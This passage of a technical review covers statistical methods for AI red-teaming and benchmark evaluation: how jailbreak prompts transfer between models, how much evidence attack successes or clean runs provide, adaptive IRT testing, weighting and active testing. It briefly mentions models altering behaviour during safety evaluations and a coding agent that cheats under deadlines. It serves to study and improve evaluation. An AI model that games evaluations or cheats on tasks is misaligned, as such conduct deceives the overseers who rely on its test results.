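Attacks also transfer unevenly between models. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful prompts from their competition on all the models. The 44 prompts that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others. None of the prompts that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. A developer who tested a strong model only with prompts found against a weak one could therefore measure an attack success rate of zero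 and miss failures that a direct search would find.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that prompts that beat robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses. Participants could also adapt a successful prompt from one model to another, which may have made transfer look easier than it is.

The ranking also changed on the shared prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro had by far the highest success rate in the competition, but on the shared set its rate was 45%, below Qwen (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%). The set contains only prompts that worked at least once, so success rates on it don't reflect how many attempts people needed to find those prompts. Many prompts also failed when rerun on the model they had originally beaten, as expected if luck played a part in the first success.

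As with adaptive audits, when testers search for attacks on each system separately, they compare the systems under the same procedure, not on the same prompts. Testers can instead use the same prompts on both systems, but the comparison is fair only if the source of those prompts favours neither system. Prompts found by attacking an unrelated third system come closer to meeting this condition than prompts found by attacking one of the two.

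### What a success or a clean result is evidence of

A high attack success rate is often taken as the mark of a good procedure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that what matters is whether the procedure behaves differently on safe and unsafe systems. Let q₁ be the probability that it finds a failure in an unsafe system, and q₀ the probability that it reports one in an acceptably safe system. If it finds nothing, the odds that the system is unsafe change by the likelihood ratio

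(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, the ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. Someone who started at even odds should now put the probability that the system is unsafe at 10%. Kaur measures the strength of this evidence in bits. Each bit halves or doubles the odds, so a ratio of 1/9 is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits.

If q₁ and q₀ are both 0.9, the procedure succeeds equally often against both kinds of system, so the ratio is 1 and neither a clean run nor a success provides any evidence. With rates of 0.9 and 0.85, five clean runs together provide only 2.92 bits, less than one clean run of the first procedure. The attack success rate on unsafe systems is 90% in all three cases.

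When a tester keeps trying until an answer is flagged, finding one is weak evidence that the system is unsafe, but finding none after many tries is strong evidence that it is safe. Suppose a judge flags 5% of an unsafe system's answers and 1% of a safe system's. A flagged answer on a single try multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by 5. With up to 100 tries, the tester is almost certain to find a flagged answer from the unsafe system and 63% likely to find one from the safe system, so finding one multiplies the odds by only about 1.6. Finding none in 100 tries divides the odds by about 60.

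This is partly an argument for skilled red teaming. Kaur calculates that a clean result on a fixed list of 520 prompts provides only 0.38 bits of evidence for a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 over 1 in 1,000. A single clean run of a procedure that separates safe from unsafe systems well can provide much more.

A trial here is a whole campaign. An expert who sends 100 prompts, choosing each in response to the last answer, has completed one trial. A second trial requires a different person or random seed to start again without any information from the first. Counting the prompts as 100 trials would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

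Both probabilities are also hard to estimate. Measuring q₁ requires a reference model that definitely has the unwanted behaviour. Kaur says laboratories often build such models but almost never report their procedures' success rates on them. Measuring q₀ requires a model that is acceptably safe, which is harder to establish. Kaur's values of 0.9 and 0.1 are illustrations, not estimates for any real procedure.

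### Proving that a failure exists

Red teamers can reply that they never meant to estimate a frequency, and Chouldechova and colleagues accept this for much of the field. Red teaming can serve as an "existence proof" that a system is capable of some behaviour. For this purpose, as with an audit transcript, one verified case is enough, however many tries it took.

The case does need verification independent of the search. Kaur notes that a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that a system is capable of the behaviour by 1/ε, where ε is the chance of a false positive. If a judge with a 1% false alarm rate checks one answer, that factor is 100. If the same judge picks the answer out of 100 tries, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63%, so the factor is only 1.6. Someone who reads the answer afresh, or checks whether the harmful action took place, can restore most of the answer's value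 as evidence.

One successful attack can justify fixing a fault or delaying a release, but it seldom shows whether one system is safer than another. Participants in the competition found failures in all 13 models, including some whose success rates per attempt differed 17-fold. To claim that a new version is safer, a developer needs to test both versions with the same goals and number of attempts, and check that the judge is equally accurate on both.

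## Tests that adjust difficulty to each model

Red teams use a system's answers to find items that make it fail. Testers can also use the answers to choose items that measure the system efficiently. Computerised adaptive testing, which comes from education, gives a harder question after a correct answer and an easier one after a mistake, so test takers spend little time on questions that are far too easy or too hard.

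### How the test chooses items

The method relies on item response theory (IRT), a family of formulas for the chance that a test taker answers an item correctly. In the two-parameter version, that chance is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

The target quantity θ is the model's ability. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which the chance of success is 50%, and its discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance rises around that point. The tester first estimates a and b for every item from the results of models that have already taken the test. This step is called calibration. Testing a new model then goes as follows:

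1. Start with an estimate of its ability, usually 0, the average on the scale.
2. Choose the unused item that is most informative at the current estimate.
3. Record the answer and re-estimate the ability from all the answers so far.
4. Repeat until the estimate is precise enough or the test reaches its maximum length.

An item's information is a²P(1 − P). With a = 1, it peaks at 0.25 when difficulty equals ability and falls to 0.10 when the item is two units too easy or too hard. Doubling the discrimination of a well-matched item quadruples its information. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information, so 100 well-matched items with a = 1 give the same precision as 25 with a = 2.

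Suppose abilities follow a standard normal distribution and every item has a = 1. A correct answer to an item of difficulty 0 raises the most likely ability from 0 to 0.40, so the next item has a difficulty of about 0.4. Another correct answer raises the estimate to 0.74, while a mistake lowers it to 0.07.

### Equal scores from unequal models

Suppose one model has an ability of −1 and another +1. These are their chances of success on items with a = 1.

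| Item difficulty | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50% | 88% |
| 0 | 27% | 73% |
| +1 | 12% | 50% |

If a tester gives a stronger and a weaker model only items at their own levels, both score 50%. The equal scores hide the difference in ability. They also hide the effect of difficulty on errors, since the stronger model fails half of the hard items and the weaker model fails half of the easy ones. A longer test would not correct this, because ability is a common cause of which items a model receives and how it answers them.

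*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) found that plain averages still ranked systems well when half of the results were missing at random. The averages failed badly when difficulty influenced which results were missing, while IRT kept a rank correlation above 0.95 with the true order with only 30% of the results.

Testers can convert an ability estimate into an ordinary score by combining the model's actual answers with its predicted chance of success on each item it did not receive. If a large bank contains equal numbers of items from the three rows above, the predicted scores are about 30% and 70%. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) uses this kind of conversion because the raw pass rate on the most informative items may differ from the pass rate on the whole benchmark.

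### Why the ability estimate can still be right

The probability of a complete test record is the product of two parts:

[chance of choosing each item, given the history] × [chance of each answer, given the item and θ].

An adaptive test chooses items using only the recorded answers and the item parameters. Given those, the probability of choosing each item doesn't depend on the model's true ability, θ, so it cancels when the tester compares how well different values of θ explain the record. The tester can therefore estimate ability from the probability of the answers alone, as with a fixed set of items.

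Donald Rubin introduced the general idea in 1976, in work on when analysts can ignore why data are missing. Mislevy and Wu (1996), in *Missing Responses and IRT Ability Estimation*, applied it to adaptive tests, where the missing data are answers to items the test taker never received.

The tester in the two-topic example also used only recorded answers, but could not tell whether the topic mattered. An adaptive test differs because it uses other models' results to determine how hard each item is. The formula then predicts how the new model would do on items it did not receive. These predictions take the place of overlap, so the accuracy of the ability estimate depends on the quality of the formula and the calibration. The formula also assumes that, for a model of given ability, one answer does not affect another. This assumption could fail if the items were turns in one conversation.

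In *A General Framework for Modeling Missing Data Due to Item Selection*, Jewsbury, Lu and van Rijn distinguish internal selection, based on earlier answers in the test, from external selection, based on outside information such as a student's education level. A tester who gives harder items to models from well-known laboratories is selecting externally. If the tester estimates item difficulties from those results and treats all the models as one group, the hard items will look easier than they are because mostly strong models took them.

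Modelling the laboratories as separate groups can fix this. In an adaptive test, however, grouping models by the items they received would introduce an error. Those items depend on the models' earlier answers, so grouping by them would be another case of adjusting for a common effect.

A selection rule that cancels out adds no information about θ, but it can still bias the estimate, making it wrong on average over repeated tests. For example, the earlier tester who stopped at the first failure, on question N, gets the same best-fitting failure rate as one who planned N questions and saw one failure. Only the first tester's estimates, however, are too high on average.

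### Fluid Benchmarking

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) used adaptive tests to follow language models during training. They calibrated six benchmarks on results from 102 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. They then tested six other models, each at 61 to 94 points during its training. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, the adaptive method chose very easy items at first and harder ones as the model improved. A model's raw score on such a test could stay near 50% throughout training.

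Hofmann and colleagues checked whether the results were informative beyond a single benchmark by using them to predict each model's rank on another benchmark of the same capability. The table shows the average error in the predicted ranks.

| Items per benchmark | Random items, raw accuracy | Random items, IRT ability | Adaptive items, IRT ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
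| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

Much of the improvement came from IRT scoring, which also works with random items. Adaptive selection mainly made the results steadier. With 100 items, fluctuation between successive points in training measured 19.8 for raw accuracy, 17.8 for ability estimated from random items and 6.1 for the adaptive test.

Adaptive selection also avoided mislabelled items. A 100-item adaptive test drawn from MMLU contained 0.01 of them on average, compared with 0.75 in a random test. Strong models are often marked wrong on a mislabelled item, so the item does little to distinguish strong models from weak ones, and an adaptive test seldom chooses it. Keeping the items that models fail increases the share of mislabelled items, as the earlier examples showed.

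### ATLAS

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents ATLAS, a system calibrated on more than 3,000 models. Its formula has a third parameter for the chance that a weak model still answers correctly, such as by guessing. ATLAS picks each item at random from the five most informative. It uses at least 30 items and at most 500, and stops within that range once the standard error falls below a chosen threshold.

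The table compares ATLAS at its strictest threshold with 100 randomly chosen items. The ability errors are distances from the estimate based on the whole item bank, and the score errors are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | ATLAS items | Ability error, ATLAS | Ability error, random | Score error, ATLAS | Score error, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
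| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| WinoGrande | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 4.8 | 4.9 |

ATLAS estimates ability more accurately with fewer items. Its errors in the ordinary benchmark score are about the same as with 100 random items, so a tester who wants that score benefits mostly from running fewer items.

Agreement between the ability estimates from the short test and the full bank cannot show that the formula is right, because both estimates use it. Comparing different benchmarks gives better evidence. When Li and colleagues ranked models by ability, the rankings on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, had a correlation of 0.74 with those on MMLU's elementary mathematics questions, compared with only 0.50 when they used raw accuracy.

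Ability is also a different quantity from accuracy. Two models that scored 83.3% on WinoGrande had estimated abilities of 1.2 and 0.6, because the first did better on harder, more informative questions. For a developer who wants to know how many of the benchmark's questions a model can answer, the two models are equal.

### When one scale hides several abilities

The formula gives each model a single ability, but a model can be good at one subject and bad at another. Suppose a model's ability is +1 in mathematics and −1 in law. The mathematics items have a discrimination of 2 and the law items 1, so a well-matched mathematics item provides four times as much information as a well-matched law item. An adaptive test with enough mathematics items might select almost no others and estimate the model's ability as +1.

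On a benchmark with equal numbers of mathematics and law items, all of difficulty 0, the model would answer 88% of the mathematics items and 27% of the law items correctly, for a score of 57%. Based on an ability of +1, the tester would predict 88% and 73%, for a score of 81%. The selection rule still cancels out of the calculation, but the formula relies on the false assumption that mathematics answers are enough to predict law answers. Requiring a minimum number of items from each subject and estimating separate abilities would reveal the problem.

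Hofmann and colleagues saw a real case of this when they tried a single scale for all six benchmarks. The model Amber-6.7B's score on TruthfulQA falls during training, which indicates that it becomes less truthful. But its estimated ability on the combined scale rose, because the scale emphasised the TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend. They therefore used a separate scale for each benchmark.

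Safety benchmarks seem especially hard to combine. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed eight of them using results from up to 192 models. A single underlying ability explained 47% of the differences between models, while three abilities, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a combined safety score depends on how much the tester values each kind of behaviour.

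Using several abilities can make short tests much more accurate. She and Lin studied a data-analysis agent in regular use, with a benchmark of 519 questions. They calibrated the questions on 287 runs and tested the methods on 287 later ones. The table shows the average error in the estimated pass rate, in percentage points.

| Questions asked | Random | Adaptive, one ability | Adaptive, several abilities |
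|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.92 | 1.97 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.37 | 1.03 |

With only 50 questions, the one-ability test had a larger error than random sampling (6.46 points versus 4.41). She and Lin deployed a fixed subset chosen to cover the range of difficulty, even though it was less accurate than the adaptive test with several abilities. The fixed subset was simpler to run, and asking every version the same questions made it easier to see what had changed.

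### Models unlike those used for calibration

An item that was hard for older models may be easy for newer ones. If the tester keeps the old difficulty rating, a correct answer raises the ability estimate too much. This can also distort comparisons within one test run, because only models that reach the items rated hard benefit from the error.

Hofmann and colleagues point out that the items every calibration model failed all receive the same maximum difficulty. The adaptive test will quickly move a model stronger than those to these items, but their difficulty ratings don't show which are harder. The researchers recommend updating the calibration regularly.

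Li and colleagues tested whether their calibration on ARC, a set of science questions, carried over to other models. When they split the models at random, the average error was 0.084 in ability and 3.2 points in the reconstructed score. When they held out all 321 models of the Mixtral family, the errors rose to 0.091 and 4.4 points. When they calibrated on models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones, the errors were 0.126 and 4.4 points. These increases are modest, but the later models were not necessarily much more capable.

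*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) set a harder test by fitting several methods to weaker models and applying them to the strongest 30%. A random sample of questions beat every other method except AIPW, which corrects its predictions using the probability of selecting each question. The methods it beat included one based on IRT. The comparison used fixed subsets of questions, but adaptive tests depend on past results in the same way, so they may well have the same problem.

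In their survey of benchmark compression, Ling and colleagues likewise warn that random sampling can remain competitive when new models are much better than the old ones. They add that a short test can preserve the overall ranking but still distort the gaps between models or reverse the order of two that are close. They recommend checking short tests on newly released models and leaving a comparison unresolved when the items cannot reliably separate two models.

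Calibration can also be poor from the start. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of 18,000 conditions based on six benchmarks. Methods that can handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable rankings and item parameters when they were calibrated on few models or on models whose abilities were not normally distributed.

Discrimination may be less stable than difficulty. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that selecting items by difficulty alone gave results close to the full results. Selecting by discrimination as well reduced the rank correlation by about 0.1 on MMLU, apparently because an item's discrimination varies between languages.

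One way to test a model beyond the calibrated range is to add items. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) starts with an adaptive test on existing items. If the model's ability lies outside the range of the reference models, a search program generates new items near that ability. The reference models then answer the new items, which places the items on the existing scale. Since the program finds these items by testing one model, they may reflect that model's weaknesses, as items filtered against a reference model can.

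### Leaked items

If a model saw an item during training, it may remember the answer even if it couldn't otherwise solve the item. This inflates any score, but IRT can magnify the effect when the leaked items are hard and have high discrimination. Suppose a model of ability 0 correctly answers 12 of 24 items with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, plus six leaked items with difficulty 2 and discrimination 2. The leaked items raise its raw score from 50% to 60%, but they raise its estimated ability from 0 to about 1.6. A model with that ability would correctly answer about 83% of new items like the first 24, but this model would answer only about 50%.

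Person-fit statistics can sometimes detect such cases. They measure how unlikely a model's pattern of answers is given its estimated ability. An example of an unlikely pattern is passing hard items while failing easy ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested one such statistic on models instructed to be as cautious as possible during a safety evaluation. With the threshold set to flag 10% of ordinary models, it flagged at least 80% of runs in which the model changed its behaviour only on some items. It flagged 35% of runs in which the model was more cautious throughout, because those answers resemble the answers of a model with a different ability.

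They did not test leaked items, and a model that had memorised the whole bank could likewise look consistently able. Adaptive tests probably make memorisation even harder to detect, because they seldom give easy items to a model that seems strong. A tester who suspects a leak could add some easy items, or compare the model's results on the bank with its results on newly written items.

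## Random selection, weights and fresh confirmation

An adaptive test based on item response theory relies on a formula to predict how a model would do on the items it never received. Testers who choose items at random, with known probabilities, can estimate a failure rate without relying on such a formula. They can still favour the items that interest them, as long as they correct for this afterwards.

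### Weighting each answer

Suppose a pool contains 20 hard items, which a system fails 50% of the time, and 80 easy ones, which it fails 5% of the time. The failure rate for the whole pool is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5% = 14%. A tester looking for failures draws a hard item 80% of the time, putting each item back afterwards. In 100 draws, the tester sees about 40 failures on 80 hard items and 1 failure on 20 easy ones, so the observed rate is 41%.

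Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by giving less weight to the items that the tester favoured. Hard items make up 20% of the pool but 80% of the draws, so each hard answer gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and each easy answer gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. With 40 hard failures and 1 easy failure in 100 draws, the weighted total is 40 × 0.25 + 1 × 4 = 14, which matches the pool's true failure rate of 14%.

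The correction can make the estimate less precise. Each failure on an easy item now adds 4 points, and the number of such failures depends largely on luck. The weighted estimate has a standard error of 4.1 points, compared with 3.5 points for 100 items drawn evenly from the pool. Ling and colleagues also warn in their survey that uneven weights increase the variance. If the tester still favoured hard items but drew them only 44% of the time, the standard error would fall to 2.9 points, about the lowest that weighting alone can achieve here.

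### The two topics again

In the two-topic example, the tester always switched from topic A to topic B after a failure and never after a pass, which left no overlap. Suppose the tester instead chooses topic B at random, with 90% probability after a failure and 10% after a pass.

| First answer | Next topic | Runs | Failures | Probability of that topic | Failures ÷ probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
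| Failed | B | 270 | 117 | 0.9 | 130 |
| Passed | B | 70 | 17 | 0.1 | 170 |
| Failed | A | 30 | 13 | 0.1 | 130 |
| Passed | A | 630 | 153 | 0.9 | 170 |

The raw failure rates are 134/340 = 39% for B and 166/660 = 25% for A. After weighting, each topic has 300 failures per 1,000 runs, which matches the true rate of 30% for both. Each of the 17 failures on B after a pass counts ten times because, after a pass, the generator sent nine runs to A for every one it sent to B.

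The choice has to be random given the history. If the tester overrules the generator whenever an answer sounds evasive, the weights no longer describe how the tester chose. Weighting also requires overlap and a record of the probabilities, made when choosing. A tester who misremembered them as 80% and 20% would get 34% for B and 27% for A, even after dividing by the sum of the weights.

Weighting makes it much harder to estimate the effect of a whole sequence of questions than the effect of a single question, because the probabilities of all the choices in the sequence multiply. With ten even choices between two topics, only 1 run in 1,024 follows any particular sequence on average.

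### Active testing

Tests usually give each item only once, which changes the weights. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, derived suitable weights for choosing training data. Their levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE, averages the weighted results of M items drawn from a pool of N:

estimate = (v₁Y₁ + v₂Y₂ + … + v_M Y_M) / M

vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1)

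Here Yₘ is the result on the m-th item, and qₘ is the probability that the tester chose it from the N − m + 1 items still available. If all the remaining items were equally likely to be chosen, the weight is 1. For the first of ten draws from the pool above, a hard item has q = 0.8/20 = 0.04 and a weight of 0.32, while an easy item has q = 0.2/80 = 0.0025 and a weight of 3.73. These weights are a little closer to 1 than 0.25 and 4, because a test without repeats uses up the pool. If the tester uses every item in the pool, all the weights are 1.

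Farquhar and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased if every remaining item has some chance of being picked at every step. A tester who never drew easy items would miss their contribution and get 10% on average instead of 14%. A tester with a rigid rule, such as "always take the item that looks most likely to fail", can meet the condition by picking uniformly at random from the pool with a small probability at each step and following the rule otherwise.

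*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) applied LURE to evaluation, where the main cost is often paying experts for the correct answers. In theory, the best rule chooses items in proportion to how badly the system does on them, which for a pass-or-fail test means drawing only failures. If 14 of 100 items are failures and the tester draws each of them with probability 1/14, the first item drawn has a weight of 14/100, so a single draw gives the exact failure rate. This rule requires knowing in advance which items the system fails, so in practice another model, called a surrogate, predicts where the system will go wrong.

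Active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling for the same precision on the simpler image datasets, and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. The choice of surrogate mattered a good deal. In one experiment with a classifier trained on only 250 pictures of clothing, choosing items by the classifier's own uncertainty was worse than choosing at random. The best surrogate was a random forest, a simpler type of model that makes different mistakes from the classifier.

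Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the method's computation enough to use it on language models. Their surrogate is a language model with a few labelled examples in its prompt and no further training. It can also be much smaller than the system under test. For example, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 worked well as a surrogate for the 70-billion-parameter version. Across four text-classification datasets, the estimate's error was a median of 32% lower than with random sampling.

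However, the large surrogate failed when used to test the large model on sentences from film reviews. Of the 45 sentences on which the model appeared to do worst, 75% had the wrong label. A good surrogate predicts that the model will do well on such sentences and gives them a low probability of being selected, so any that are selected probably have both a large apparent error and a large weight. Removing the suspect sentences solved the problem.

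### Adding predictions

Predictions can also improve the estimate itself. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, use a separate model to guess the correct label of every item in the pool, which gives a predicted result for each. They then apply the LURE weights to

Y − λ × (predicted Y − average predicted Y).

The part in brackets averages zero over the pool, so subtracting it introduces no bias if the tester fixes λ in advance. With the same selection probabilities and the best possible λ, the variance is 1 − ρ² times that of LURE, where ρ is the correlation between the LURE estimate and the correction. A correlation of 0.8 would reduce the variance to 36% of LURE's.

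Their experiments covered images and tables of numerical data, but not language models. On the two image datasets, random sampling beat plain LURE, probably because the surrogate predicted the model's errors poorly. The new method beat both, except that one setting of λ only matched random sampling on one dataset.

A tester can go further and fill in all the missing labels with predictions. This estimator sometimes had the lowest error when Ashouritaklimi and colleagues allowed very few labels, but wrong predictions bias it. For example, an estimate with a bias of 2 points and a standard error of 2 points has a typical error of √(2² + 2²) = 2.8 points, which is lower than the 4 points of an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 4. With 16 times as many labels, the standard errors fall to 0.5 and 1. If the bias stays the same, the biased estimate then has a typical error of 2.1 points,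 which is higher than the unbiased estimate's 1 point.

Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, draw their predictions from the records of older models. Their method, Factorized Active Querying (FAQ), predicts how likely a new model is to answer each question correctly and updates the predictions during the test. A second component, Pro-Active Inference (PAI), computes the following after each question and averages the values:

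average prediction for all N questions + (result − prediction for this question) / (N × q)

If the predictions average 80% but the model's true accuracy is 70%, the second term averages −10 points and corrects the error. Bad predictions therefore make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. An ability estimate from item response theory has no such correction, so bad predictions can bias it.

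If the predicted probabilities p were exactly right, the best rule would be to choose each question with probability proportional to √(p(1 − p)), which favours questions whose outcome is most uncertain. In the pool of 20 hard and 80 easy questions, the tester would draw hard ones 36% of the time, and the standard error after 100 draws would be 2.7 points. FAQ mixes this rule with one that favours questions likely to improve its predictions. By default, it also spreads 5% of the probability evenly across all questions, so that each has some chance of being chosen.

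Wu and colleagues tested FAQ on records of about 4,400 models and 21,600 questions, using the older half of the models as history and the newer half as test cases. With complete records, random sampling needed four to five times as many questions to match FAQ's precision. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with 12,000 questions, 1,500 questions chosen by FAQ gave the same precision as about 7,500 random ones. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time, with no decline for the most recent models. On a benchmark without records of its own, random sampling needed at most 1.32 times as many questions as FAQ for the same precision.

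These intervals are approximations that rely on a large number of questions. Intervals can be guaranteed for any number of questions, but Wu and colleagues calculate that a simple version would have a margin of ±157 percentage points after 1,200 questions.

### Intervals that allow stopping at any time

An ordinary confidence interval, including the one from FAQ, is valid when the number of items is fixed in advance. A confidence sequence gives a new interval after every item, and with 95% probability all of them contain the true value, however long the test runs. The tester can therefore stop at any point and for any reason. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, developed versions that require few assumptions about the data and become arbitrarily narrow as the test continues.

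One simple construction divides the total risk of error, δ, among all possible stopping points. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) uses it to check explanations of how neural networks work internally. After n items, the interval is the observed rate plus or minus

√(log(2/δₙ) / (2n)), with δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²).

The values of δₙ add up to δ. With δ = 5%, the margin is ±26 points after 100 items and ±9.5 after 1,000. The same kind of interval for a single planned check would have margins of ±14 and ±4.3 points, so being able to stop at any time roughly doubles the width.

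Other constructions are usually narrower and use betting. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes evidence against a hypothesis as the winnings of someone who bets against it in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Suppose the hypothesis is that a system fails 10% of the time. The bettor starts with 1 unit, which is multiplied by 2.8 after each failure and by 0.8 after each pass. If the hypothesis is true, the game is fair, because 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. If the system fails the first three tests, the bettor has about 22 units, enough to reject the hypothesis at the 5% level. A tester can run such a game against every possible failure rate, and the rates not yet rejected form the confidence sequence.

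Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, built confidence sequences using FAQ's predictions and weights. They found that these sequences narrow more slowly when some selection probabilities are very small, because the bets used to construct them must stay small when a single answer might carry a huge weight. On some of their synthetic datasets, choosing questions uniformly worked better than the more adaptive rules. For weighted estimates in general, *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) provides approximate confidence sequences that become accurate in large samples.

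Developers who fix every failure they find may care more about failures they have not yet seen than about the overall failure rate. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the chance that the next session will reveal a new kind of failure. I. J. Good and Alan Turing's classic estimate of this chance is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once divided by the number of sessions. If 12 kinds have each appeared exactly once in 1,000 sessions, the estimate is 1.2%. The new bound holds no matter when the developer decides to stop testing. On records of real coding-agent sessions, it was even tighter than a Good–Turing bound that is valid only for a single planned check. An extension allows the developer to choose tasks adaptively.

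### Correcting for a known rule

Conditional likelihood corrects for selection differently. The estimate is the failure rate that makes the answers most probable, given that the tester made these particular choices.

The tester in the earlier example asks ten more questions on a topic only after a first failure, and so sees 2 failures in 11 on average when the true rate is 10%. The first answer on a followed-up topic is always a failure, so it contains no information about the rate. Conditioning on the follow-up removes that answer and leaves 1 failure in 10 on average.

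For more complicated rules, Nie and colleagues calculate the correction numerically. This requires knowing the exact rule. They also add some randomness to the choices, because a rigid rule makes the calculation unstable. In simulations with 8 to 40 samples, the correction left between 2% and 18% of the original bias. It also reduced the mean squared error, which combines bias and variance, to between 40% and 99% of its original value.

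Inverse-probability weighting is unbiased, but in the same study it multiplied the mean squared error by 2.4 to 4. The selection rule took the best-looking option at least 90% of the time, so the other options had selection probabilities as low as 2% and therefore very large weights. Neither correction can fix an old log if the tester followed a deterministic rule or did not record how the choices were made.

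### When nobody can state the probabilities

Human red teamers usually can't say how likely they were to ask a particular question. A language model acting as the auditor assigns a probability to each message it writes, but the probability of one exact wording is of little use. The tester needs the probability that the next message would have a certain feature, such as mentioning a deadline. The tester can estimate this by having the auditor write the next message many times from the same history. If 7 of 100 drafts mention a deadline, the probability is about 7%. If none do, there may be no overlap.

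A simpler method is to randomise one feature and leave everything else to the auditor. For example, a coin toss before a certain turn can decide whether the next message must mention a deadline. A human tester can write two questions and toss a coin to choose between them. Each option then has a 50% probability by design, however the conversation reached that point.

If the choices were neither random nor reproducible, the log cannot be used to estimate the average failure rate. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) shows that such an audit can still test the hypothesis that the system performs acceptably on every sizeable subgroup of items, for example that it fails at most 10% of the time on each. The auditor bets against this hypothesis, as in the game above, and can pick the next subgroup on a hunch, but each item must be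 drawn at random from the chosen subgroup. If the hypothesis is true, no choice of subgroup gives the auditor an advantage.

An auditor who wins the game, sometimes after only 20 observations, has shown that the system does too badly on at least one subgroup, but has not measured the failure rate there. Zhou and colleagues prove that an auditor's failure to win can certify the whole system only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find a failing subgroup whenever one exists. They warn against claiming that a system is generally robust because it passed a weak auditor's test.

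### Testing a suspicion on new items

A tester can also leave the exploratory record uncorrected and collect new evidence. The tester explores freely, writes down the suspected dependence, and then tests it on items that were not used in the exploration. This method doesn't require knowing how the suspicion arose, so it works whether the suspicion came from a hunch or an automated auditor.

The written statement should specify the groups of items, what counts as a failure, how many items to use and which comparison will test the claim. The medical tester might write that the chatbot fails more often on questions drawn at random from a medical bank than on questions from a legal one. The new questions should come from those banks and not be variants of the ones that failed. If the chatbot is equally reliable on both banks, the chance of a false alarm is the usual 5%, no matter how selectively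 the tester explored.

When the tester can add or remove the suspected feature, pairs of items that differ only in that feature are better. Suppose an audit suggests that deadlines make a coding agent cheat. The tester writes 200 new tasks, each in one version with a deadline and one without. If the agent cheats only with the deadline in 30 pairs and only without it in 10, the deadline raises the cheating rate by 10 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 0.2% of the time. The deadline also makes the prompt longer, so a third version with an irrelevant sentence of the same length would help rule out length as the explanation.

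The main drawback of fresh confirmation is the number of new items it requires. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 10% and 20%, a tester needs about 200 items in each group. For 10% and 15%, the number is about 690, and for rare failures with rates of 1 and 2 in 1,000, it is about 23,500. The exploratory items don't count towards these numbers, because including them would bring back the selection bias. The tester should also expect a smaller effect than the exploration suggested.

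Testing many suspicions requires a stricter threshold for each. If a tester checks 20 false suspicions independently at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A threshold of 0.25% keeps that chance below 5% but requires more items.

If the budget doesn't allow a separate confirmation stage, the tester can split the data during exploration. Nie and colleagues describe a version that takes two samples at each step, using one to decide what to test next and keeping the other for the estimate. The estimate is unbiased, but it uses only half the data. In their short simulations, its mean squared error was 1% to 35% higher than that of the biased average.

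New items also lose their independence once a developer changes the system in response to the results and retests it on the same items. The developer then needs either another new set or a holdout set protected by limits on how much each test reveals.

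## Why repeated use of a hidden test set can mislead

Developers often score each new version of a system on the same holdout set, a collection of test items that they never train on. Even if they never see the items, they can learn a little about them from each score, and if they act on the scores, they gradually fit the system to those items. The system then scores better on the reused set than on fresh items from the same source, which is called adaptive overfitting.

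### Freedman's paradox

The problem can arise from using the same data just twice. Suppose a tester records 50 content features of each of 100 prompts, along with a score for the system's response to each prompt. None of the features is related to the scores. The tester fits a regression with all 50 features, keeps those that look promising, and fits a second regression with only those.

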